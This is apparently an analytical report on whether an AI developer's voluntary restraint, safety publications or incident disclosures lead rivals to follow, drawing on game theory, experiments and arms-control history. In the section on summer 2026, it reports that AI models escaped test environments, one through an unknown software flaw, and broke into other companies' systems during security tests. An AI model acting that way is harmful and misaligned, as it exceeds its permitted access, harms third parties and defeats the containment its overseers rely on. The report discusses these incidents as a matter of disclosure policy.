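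Counting chips would not have revealed the acceleration at Anthropic either. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration, with much uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Some proposed international agreements would track chips and check what they run, but competitors currently have no right to check one another's chips this way.

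### Why rivals cannot simply ask each other

OpenAI complained of not knowing whether its rivals follow comparable safety standards, and reading their published policies only partly solves this problem. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that developers define dangerous capabilities so differently that third parties struggle to compare their requirements or verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

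Companies could exchange the missing details privately, but antitrust law limits what they can safely discuss. American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay new models could fall under the ban, and courts can treat private exchanges of future plans as evidence of such an agreement. Amodei takes little legal risk by announcing Anthropic's delay on his own but would take more by trading training schedules with Altman. Sharing a safety method or the details of an accident is less risky because it reveals little about when the company will launch its next product.

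It is unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow a joint slowdown, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Amodei says companies would need exemptions to coordinate in specific areas, while Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before it works on safety. These positions are compatible because a company can adopt safeguards alone, but a common limit on the pace of development requires an agreement with other companies.

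Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, opposes an exemption because it would let a few powerful companies write the rules for everyone else. Sharing information through an independent evaluator might avoid some of these difficulties, particularly if the evaluator published only whether each company had kept its promises. But an evaluator that told one company about another's plans could create the same legal problem as a direct conversation between them.

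## How do rivals use what a developer discloses?

When a developer publishes a safety method, its rivals can use it to make their models safer or to move faster without taking on more risk. When it reveals its capabilities, a rival that is far behind may give up, while a close one may speed up. When it reports an incident, people may ask why other companies have reported nothing.

### Safety methods

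When one firm's research benefits other firms, economists call the benefit a spillover. Suppose a rival's current pace carries a 20% risk of disaster, and the risk is proportional to its pace. The first mover then publishes a method that halves the risk at any pace. The rival can keep its pace and cut its risk to 10%, or double its pace and stay at 20%. If it moves 50% faster, its risk is 15%, so it is both safer and more competitive than before.

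In Gan's model, better safety research led developers to speed up, which offset only about a quarter of its benefit. Publishing a safety method would therefore still make everyone safer.

Some safety methods also make models more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on training AI with human feedback, partly to make AI do what people want. The technique later helped companies turn language models into commercial chatbots.

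A disclosure may also encourage a lagging rival to deploy a technology too early. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard deploys the risky technology only after catching up with the leader. Knowledge that helps it catch up could remove its reason for caution. This is a reason to publish methods that reduce risk without narrowing the gap, such as better ways to isolate a model during tests.

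### When capability news discourages or spurs a rival

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability, x, between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance, k, is x − s. The first state's chance of winning is

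e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead in performance matters. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1 and 73% of the time if m is 10.

The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is the enmity between them.

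If both states know they are equally capable, then with these payoffs each chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1. When η is 0.9, both choose full safety if m is 2, but the chance of disaster is 56% if m is 5 and 78% if m is 10. News that a rival is close therefore has a spur effect in a decisive race, because each side can greatly improve its chances of winning by slightly reducing safety.

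A large capability gap has the opposite effect. The leader can be careful because the laggard could overtake it only by taking risks so great that winning would be worth little (the discouragement effect). If the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by η, again up to 1. A gap of 0.1 leads to an 89% chance of disaster, a gap of 0.45 to a 50% chance, and a gap of 0.9 or more to no chance.

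Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which both states' capabilities are public with one in which each state knows only its own. When capabilities are private, weak states cut corners and strong ones are more careful. In their main example, public information is safer when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6, and private information is safer when it is above 6. In a very decisive race with public information, any two states that are close in capability take large risks. With private information, the danger comes mainly from races in which both states are weak, which are less common.

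The danger grows if the loser's tests can also cause harm, as they probably could in AI. When the winner and the loser contribute equally to overall safety and η is 0.9, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose a safety level up to 45% lower than when only the winner's safety counts. They choose less safety because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the spur effect with Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The United States, which had underestimated Soviet progress, then gave its own delayed programme higher priority and put a satellite in orbit four months later.

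Their missile example is harder to interpret. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans built missiles faster instead of giving up, and by 1961 they had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the boasts failed to discourage the United States because the Soviet Union never proved them. But a rich country that thinks it is behind may spend more to catch up, and their model leaves this out because it fixes each side's capability.

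If Amodei is right that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, news of one developer's capabilities is more likely to spur its rivals than to discourage them. Such news includes METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI's perplexity scores and any announcement that a developer is withholding a powerful model, as OpenAI initially did with GPT-2 in 2019.

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues is only a rough guide to a developer's voluntary disclosures. Its public scenario reveals both sides' capabilities, but a first mover that publishes its own results still does not know where its rivals stand. They also treat the amount of information as fixed and leave voluntary disclosure to future work.

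### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can offer its knowledge in exchange for restraint instead of giving it away. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models two states racing towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that is an unknown distance away and ends the race. A state that does research may also make smaller discoveries, which bring immediate benefits, and may cause accidents that harm both states.

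Under one deal that has been studied, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

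In one of the paper's examples, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its knowledge because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. A larger penalty for losing can make a deal easier to reach. When they reduce the penalty from 4 to 1 per period, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

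The leader could pay the laggard not to race instead of sharing knowledge, but such a deal may collapse. The gap would widen until the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing before the gap grew that large. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. But a first mover that publishes everything at once weakens its bargaining position, because it has nothing left to withhold if a rival speeds up.

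Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was such a bargain, because the United States was not committed to helping states that signed and was willing to help some that did not. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that states that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

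### Why silence can look suspicious

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that companies may reveal unflattering facts without any legal duty. Suppose each company has a safety score that it can prove but cannot fake, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If customers assume that silent companies average 50, every company with a score above 50 gains by publishing it. The silent companies now have scores between 0 and 50, so customers lower their assumption to 25. Companies above 25 then publish, the assumption falls to 12.5, and this process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

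Disclosure stops before it reaches the lowest-scoring companies if publishing is harmful to them. Suppose publishing hurts a company as much as losing 10 points, perhaps because of lawsuits. A company with a score of 20 would be left with 10, which is also the average score of the companies below it. It gains nothing by publishing, so everyone below 20 stays silent. If the loss is 20 points, everyone below 40 stays silent, and at 50 points nobody publishes.

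Companies with low scores can also stay silent when customers don't know which companies have checked their records. Suppose publishing is free, but 25 companies out of 100 have no score to publish because they have never checked. Their average would be 50. Another 25 know that their scores are below 33, averaging about 17, and say nothing. Customers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they assume that a silent company scores about 33. That is higher than any score in the second group, so those companies do better by not publishing. If only 4 companies in 100 had not checked, only companies with scores below about 17 would benefit from silence.

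An incident report can therefore put pressure on other companies by giving them a reason to check for the same problem. Once those companies have had time to check, outsiders are less likely to attribute their silence to ignorance.

### The incident reports of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The first break-in to become public was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before any of the developers came forward.

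| Company | When it learned of the incident | When it disclosed it | Immediate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Earlier the same week | 16 July | It detected the attack itself |
| OpenAI | 19–20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face had already made the attack public |
| Anthropic | 23–24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its records |
| Meta | Probably late July | 5 August | A news report |
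| Google | Late July | 18 September | A newspaper's questions |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know which model was involved. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source of the attack.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and went public just one day later. But by then investigators were already looking for the attacker, so silence would have been risky. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

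The first announcement left out a lot. Fortune (2026) reported that within three days AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI published updates on 28 and 29 July and a full technical report in August.

Of the four disclosures, only Anthropic's clearly followed from a rival's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) credits OpenAI's announcement with prompting the company's review. Anthropic began searching on 23 July and had found all three break-ins by the next day. The earliest dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have gone undetected for much longer.

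OpenAI's announcement is a better explanation for Anthropic's search than for its decision to publish the results. Anthropic could have told the three victims privately, although by 27 July it had also told Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests, so a leak was possible. It may also have expected to compare well with OpenAI. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then stressed that its own models had used an open internet connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out. It also pointed out that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic urged other developers to run similar reviews, which made it harder for them to say they had not looked.

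Irregular connects the later cases. It told NPR (2026) that Meta's incident was the same kind as Anthropic's. It also said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*. The timing suggests that Anthropic's search helped reveal the other incidents. Some news reports also link Irregular to OpenAI's break-in, but OpenAI's technical report describes a test environment that OpenAI ran itself.

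Meta confirmed its incident on Wednesday 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The news site The Information had already reported it, citing unnamed sources, in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Fortune also says that Meta's confirmation came after that article, though it dates the article to Thursday. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), and declined to give NPR more details. Meta may have been preparing an announcement, but the order of events suggests that press reporting directly prompted the confirmation.

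Google publicly confirmed break-ins by its Gemini model on 18 September, just over six weeks after all three of its rivals' incidents had become public and after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that the break-ins happened in May and that Irregular told Google about them in late July. Google informed the victims and federal authorities. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had seen no need for public disclosure because the break-ins caused no harm and the model stopped once it recognised real systems.

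Legal duties do not seem to explain the sequence. The posts by OpenAI and Anthropic mention no obligation to publish. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter with a request for federal disclosure obligations for tests of advanced models, which suggests that none existed. Other laws may have required private notice to victims or authorities, but such notice would not have informed rivals.

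In simple unraveling, the companies with the best records disclose first. The order here does not fit that pattern, since OpenAI's case was probably the most serious and came first because the victim had noticed. The theory does predict silence like Google's when disclosure would hurt a company and outsiders do not know whether it has anything to report. The incidents later contributed to pauses in training, but disclosing them led to only one clear case of a developer following a rival.

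### Fission research and the meaning of silence

Rivals can also learn from what a first mover stops publishing, as Soviet physicists did during the Second World War. Early in 1939, soon after German chemists had split the uranium atom, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. On 2 February, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists might withhold their results if they found that fission released neutrons, the particles needed to sustain a chain reaction.

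Joliot-Curie's team found such neutrons and published the result on 18 March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who had similar results, asked an American journal to delay their papers while colleagues appealed to Joliot-Curie again. He refused in early April, saying the proposal was reasonable but too late because the American press had already heard about related work. Szilard and Fermi then published too. On 22 April, Joliot-Curie's team estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction look possible.

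Two days later, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth alerted the German military to the possibility of nuclear explosives. The French papers probably contributed to such interest, but German scientists had discovered fission and could have measured the neutrons themselves. One refusal was enough to end Szilard's plan because it needed every leading laboratory to take part.

American physicists tried again in 1940 and, with the war under way, persuaded their journals to hold back sensitive papers. Emery-Xu and colleagues link this secrecy to rising decisiveness, because a bomb now looked achievable. Secrecy may have slowed Germany. The Americans withheld their graphite measurements, while a German team wrongly concluded in 1941 that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor. Historians disagree about how much this mistake delayed the German project.

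The same secrecy alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh to see how others had responded to a discovery about fission he had published in an American journal in 1940. He found no response, and he saw that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

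Flyorov could draw this conclusion because physicists had published openly in 1939. A developer that regularly reports its capabilities and then stops could alert its rivals in the same way, but one that has always been secretive would reveal less by staying silent. It is unclear how much Flyorov's letter contributed to the Soviet decision to resume uranium research in September 1942, because Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about the bomb in autumn 1941.

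## What do people do in experiments when an opponent cooperates first?

Psychologists and economists study how people respond to restraint by having them play games for points or money against an opponent who cooperates first. The experimenters can decide how the opponent behaves and which players face each behavior, so they can compare the players' responses to see what effect the opponent's behavior had.

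### Osgood's rules for moving first

In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one Cold War power to start winding down the arms race without waiting for a treaty. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. President Kennedy took similar steps towards the Soviet Union in 1963.

*Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) lists ten rules, four of which protect the side that moves first. Under these rules, that side keeps enough nuclear and conventional forces to answer an attack, takes larger risks only as the opponent reciprocates, and spreads its steps across different fields and places to avoid becoming weak in any one of them.

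Three rules encourage the opponent to respond. The first mover makes clear that its whole policy has changed, announces each step in advance, and invites a response without specifying which one, because a precise demand sounds like a threat. It also avoids opening with a large, sudden step, which the opponent could take for a lack of confidence and answer with more aggression.

The first mover shows that it is sincere by following the remaining rules. It carries out each step on schedule whatever the opponent has promised, continues for a considerable time even if the opponent doesn't respond, and chooses steps that are easy to verify.

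An AI developer using GRIT might announce a two-week delay in releasing a finished model, let an outside evaluator confirm that the model exists, and invite competitors to take their own safety steps. If one did, the next delay might last four weeks. If none did, the developer would try another two-week delay while keeping its training plans ready in case a competitor rushed ahead.

Unlike a tit-for-tat player, a player using GRIT explains its moves, and it can break a cycle of retaliation because it keeps offering small concessions. If the opponent never responds, those concessions lower the player's payoff. Under the payoffs in the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, a developer that restrained itself in one quarter out of four against a rival that always races would average 27 a quarter, instead of the 30 it would get by always racing.

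Small steps are also weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose 90% of sincere developers and 80% of opportunists would make each pause. Ten pauses would then raise a rival's confidence that a developer is sincere from 40% to 68%, provided opportunists decided afresh each time. But an opportunist waiting for a bigger prize might make all ten. Bidgood cites a similar objection by Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, that nothing in GRIT ensures an opponent will stay trustworthy when the stakes rise.

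Osgood seems to have become more concerned over time about the risk that the other side defects. Under his 1962 rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the first mover was to carry on even if tensions rose elsewhere. Bidgood notes that a longer list from 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the first mover if the other side defects.

### Does GRIT produce more cooperation?

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They told players that the opponent was a person, but it actually followed one of four programs:

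- GRIT, which stated its general intentions, announced its choices truthfully and sometimes retaliated when players exploited it.
- A competitive program that used its announcements to deceive.
- Tit-for-tat without any messages.
- A control program that cooperated half the time.

GRIT produced more cooperation from both groups and individuals than any of the other three programs did. The result for groups matters because companies make decisions in groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals. If Lindskold and Collins divided the players evenly, though, only eight groups and eight individuals faced each program.

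The difference disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds. All four programs behaved identically in those rounds, cooperating every time and announcing nothing, so this does not necessarily mean that GRIT had stopped working.

The tit-for-tat program sent no messages, so GRIT may have done better because of its messages rather than its moves. A 1981 experiment tested different messages. After ten rounds, the opponent gave some players a note saying, in effect, that it would cooperate if they did. Others got a note saying that it would cooperate because both sides had to do so to score the most points. Both notes produced more cooperation than no note. The second note, which set no condition, produced more than the first, especially in the final rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and was easiest to exploit.

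This result fits poorly with the model by Han and colleagues, in which developers facing moderate risk do better if their restraint is conditional. The model assumes that opportunists will exploit unconditional restraint whenever they benefit from doing so. In the experiment, a conditional offer may have sounded like bargaining, and the players had little to gain from exploiting a friendly opponent.

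Retaliation may make later conciliation more effective. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976) let 60 women threaten a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty and impose it if the opponent did not cooperate. The opponent retaliated at a fixed level, then switched to honest promises of cooperation. At first, players who had received an equal penalty in retaliation responded more cooperatively to these promises than players who had received half or double the penalty. But in a later experiment with 120 players, combining GRIT with tit-for-tat worked no better than GRIT alone.

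### How second movers and followers respond

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. If the first player cooperates, the second does not risk being exploited but can still earn more by defecting. In one-shot games that Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues ran in the 1990s, about 75% of Japanese and 61% of American second players cooperated after the first player did. If the first player defected, only 12% of the Japanese and none of the Americans cooperated.

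At those rates, a first mover can benefit from cooperating. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and a rival certain to answer racing with racing, a first mover gains by restraining itself whenever the rival has more than a 40% chance of reciprocating. But Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton found in 2001 that second players reciprocated less often when doing so cost them more and as they gained experience.

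Researchers use public-goods games to study the same question in groups. Each player chooses how much money to put into a common pool, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among the players. In a 2001 experiment with 44 students, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found that about half gave more when others gave more, though most of these students gave somewhat less than the others' average. About 30% gave nothing, regardless of how much the others gave.

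When followers give less than the leader, the shortfall can wipe out the leader's gain from cooperating. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to each player. If the leader gives all 20 and the three followers give 10 each, each follower ends up with 30 tokens and the leader with 20, the same as if nobody had given anything.

Leading by example usually raises contributions, but leaders tend to give more than their followers and to cut back when followers repeatedly give less. Werner Güth and colleagues found in 2007 that followers gave considerably more when the leader could exclude a member from the group. Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden tested something closer to safety restraint in 2003, with a game where players could invest in an activity that harmed the whole group. Followers whose leader set a good example invested 13% less in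 that activity than players without such a leader.

People who exploit a cooperator may keep doing so. Frozen Evolution, a biology textbook, describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma that 58 first-year students at the University of Bern played for money. After defecting against a cooperative opponent, one large group of students almost always cooperated in the next round, while a group about twice as large almost always defected again.

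### When deference invites a challenge

In a game of chicken, the best response to an opponent who always gives way is to push ahead. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, by Benard, Berg and Mize, reports two experiments with a game of this kind, in which undergraduates played simulated partners over 35 rounds. In each round, the two sides competed for 50 points and could challenge or defer. If both deferred, they got 15 points each. If only one challenged, that player took all 50. If both challenged, the winner got 50 and the loser lost 100. Players could also pay to improve their odds of winning a fight.

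When better odds cost 75 points, players challenged 58% of the time against partners who had previously deferred to them and 46% of the time against partners who had challenged them. When better odds cost only 10 points, they did so 85% and 70% of the time, respectively. At a price of 25 points, there was no clear difference in either experiment. Players therefore challenged deferential partners more often at the highest and lowest prices, and did not challenge aggressive partners significantly more often at any price.

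At the highest price, players deferred 42% of the time to partners who had deferred to them before, even though challenging a partner who deferred again would have earned them 50 points instead of 15. At the lowest price, they deferred only 15% of the time. If AI developers behave similarly, a rival that can cheaply add staff or computing power would be more likely to take advantage of a competitor's pause.

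Unlike Lindskold and Collins's GRIT opponent, the deferential partners never explained themselves, and the most deferential ones never fought back. These differences may matter, but Benard and colleagues also used a different game, so comparing the two sets of results does not show how much explanations or retaliation would have protected these partners.

### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played rival companies in a technology race. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform, 340 finished.

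In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

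Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

These rules imply the following expected earnings, in points, for a nine-round race.

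| Player's choices | Opponent's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

The game makes restraint very easy to exploit. A player whose opponent always chooses Safe can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once, with little risk even when the maximum risk is 90%. When the maximum is 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe.

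Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and that a person's taste for gambling would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both treatments. The researchers then added the 10% treatment, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But this group played later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between treatments were not statistically significant.

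The opponent's last move predicted behaviour better. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. A player who would choose Unsafe 45% of the time after a safe move would thus choose it about 66% of the time after an unsafe one. Players tended to respond to a safe move with a safe move of their own, but far from always.

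Part of this pattern may reflect differences between pairs, since two players who both like to race will appear to be copying each other. When Fernández Domingos and Han used a model that let each pair have its own level of unsafe play, the link with the opponent's last move was weaker and not quite statistically significant. They had not planned the analysis of opponents' moves in advance, and they caution that it does not establish cause and effect. Comparing only round-two moves would be more convincing, because the researchers matched players at random and players could not have influenced their opponents' first moves.

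The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant at the usual threshold, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, in which those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

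If being behind does make rivals less careful, a leader's pause could calm a lagging rival by narrowing the gap. But if the rival then passed the leader, the leader could become worried and be tempted to start racing again.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared them with the people in the original experiment. They used 60 sequences of play from each of seven models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for some of the models were:

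| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People varied more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. People used all 11, whereas all of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two, both of which began with each side choosing Safe. In another grouping, whose types Pham and colleagues describe as rough, about half the people fitted a type that tended to start with Unsafe and then respond to the opponent. Someone who opens with restraint may therefore face an aggressive first move from an opponent who would have reciprocated later.

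The opponent's previous move best predicted unsafe choices by both people and Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, while two Gemini models responded mainly to the maximum risk. A model could therefore choose Unsafe about as often as people do and still respond quite differently to an opponent's restraint.

Some of these choices may reflect confusion rather than strategy. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that was not one of the seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. It never chose Unsafe when the prompt described the game as a technology race, but did so up to about a third of the time when the prompt used a different story for the same game. The seven models may understand the game better, but these results show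 why researchers cannot simply use language models in place of people.

### What the experiments leave untested

None of these races or dilemmas included a disaster that would hurt everyone. In the AI race, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether fear of a shared disaster would make rivals match a pause, although that fear is the main reason theorists give for expecting them to.

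The stakes were also tiny. Fernández Domingos and Han capped bonuses at £5, and Benard and colleagues paid everyone $15 however they played. Clark and Sefton found that people reciprocate less when it costs them more, which suggests that a company with billions at stake would be harder to win over than a student with a few pounds. But executives also have more reason to consider how a competitor will respond next year, which could make them more willing to cooperate.

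Programmed opponents let researchers measure a player's response cleanly, but they follow their script even when a real first mover would give up. Players may also guess that the opponent isn't real. Benard and colleagues removed 11 of the 120 people in their first experiment for becoming suspicious. People can also be uncooperative for other reasons. *Facing the Grim Truth*, which studies repeated games against robots, notes that a significant proportion of players always defect, even in games long enough to sustain cooperation.

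Players in most of these experiments also learned immediately what their opponent had done, but a company deciding whether to match a competitor's training delay may have no direct evidence that the delay is real. Most of the players faced only one opponent and answered only to themselves, while a company has to consider several competitors and persuade its investors, employees and board.

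## How did rival states respond when one side held back first?

States that hold back first risk far more than players in an experiment, and may wait years to learn how a rival has responded. In two of six well-known attempts between 1906 and 2022, the rival responded within weeks with steps of its own. In another the rival ignored the offer, in a fourth it built more warships, and in a fifth it signed a treaty and secretly broke it. In the latest attempt, 37 other states have followed the first mover, but its main rivals have not.

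### Battleships and the Hague conference, 1906–1908

In July 1906, Britain's new Liberal government cut the naval programme it had inherited. It would start three new Dreadnought-type battleships instead of four, two ocean-going destroyers instead of five, and eight submarines instead of twelve. Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1906-7*, the official record of the debate, gives the saving as £2.5 million out of £9.3 million. For the following year, the government planned two large armoured ships instead of four, with a third only if a coming peace conference at The Hague failed to agree on reducing armaments.

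Edmund Robertson, a British minister, announced these cuts in Parliament, so Germany could see them, but it had reason to think Britain was giving up little. Robertson called the Navy's strength "overwhelming" and said that foreign navies had progressed less than expected. Britain had also trimmed its announced programme in each of the three previous years, according to Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, so another cut did not clearly mark a change of policy. Arthur Lee, an opposition MP, reported a suspicion abroad that Britain wanted to restrict its rivals' legitimate growth.

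In April 1907, the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, refused to discuss disarmament at The Hague. Within a week, an MP asked the British prime minister whether he would now build the third ship (Hansard, 1907), and Britain did build it. That August, Britain offered to exchange annual building plans with any willing power (Hansard, 1908). Germany did not take up the offer, and early in 1908 it passed a law that raised its building rate from three large ships a year to four. *Dreadnought* (Ross, 2004) lists two, three and four large ships for Germany in 1906, 1907 and 1908, and three, three and two for Britain.

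Germany had committed itself to building a battle fleet in 1898 and 1900, and it passed a law to enlarge that fleet shortly before Britain's cut of July 1906, so these figures are weaker evidence of exploitation than they seem. Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, adds that Dreadnought had made all earlier battleships obsolete, which wiped out Britain's lead and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain's restraint may have made that chance look better, but Germany already wanted a larger fleet, and its Navy League was campaigning at home for more ships.

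Britain then had trouble tracking Germany's warship building. In May 1907, an MP claimed that the Admiralty had no authentic information about the armaments of six large German ships, according to Hansard. By late 1908, British officials feared that Germany was collecting materials in advance to build suddenly and quickly. Woodward notes that German industry had ample capacity to do so. Britain responded with eight new capital ships in 1909, four more than it had first planned. At Dreadnought's cost of £1.8 million per ship, the extra four came to about £7 million, nearly three times the saving from the 1906 cut.

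### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, 1963

The Soviet Union made the first attempt to stop nuclear testing by example when it announced a halt on 31 March 1958, on condition that the United States and Britain did the same. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that seven months later, after many hurried tests, all sides were observing a moratorium. It lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States needed almost eight months to restart its own atmospheric tests, which shows how a side can gain an advantage by secretly preparing to end a moratorium.

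On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union made no formal announcement but also refrained from testing, according to Russia Matters. Within ten days, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications line. Together with Britain, they signed a treaty on 5 August that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) credits Kennedy's halt with quickly leading to the treaty.

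The best-known version of this reading is the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967). He treated June to November 1963 as a partial test of the idea, which also underlies Osgood's GRIT, that friendly gestures can reduce tension enough for serious bargaining to begin. In his account, the Soviet press printed Kennedy's speech in full, and Moscow dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen. Washington then stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the United Nations. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev said he had ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers. American wheat sales and a joint declaration against putting nuclear weapons in orbit followed the treaty.

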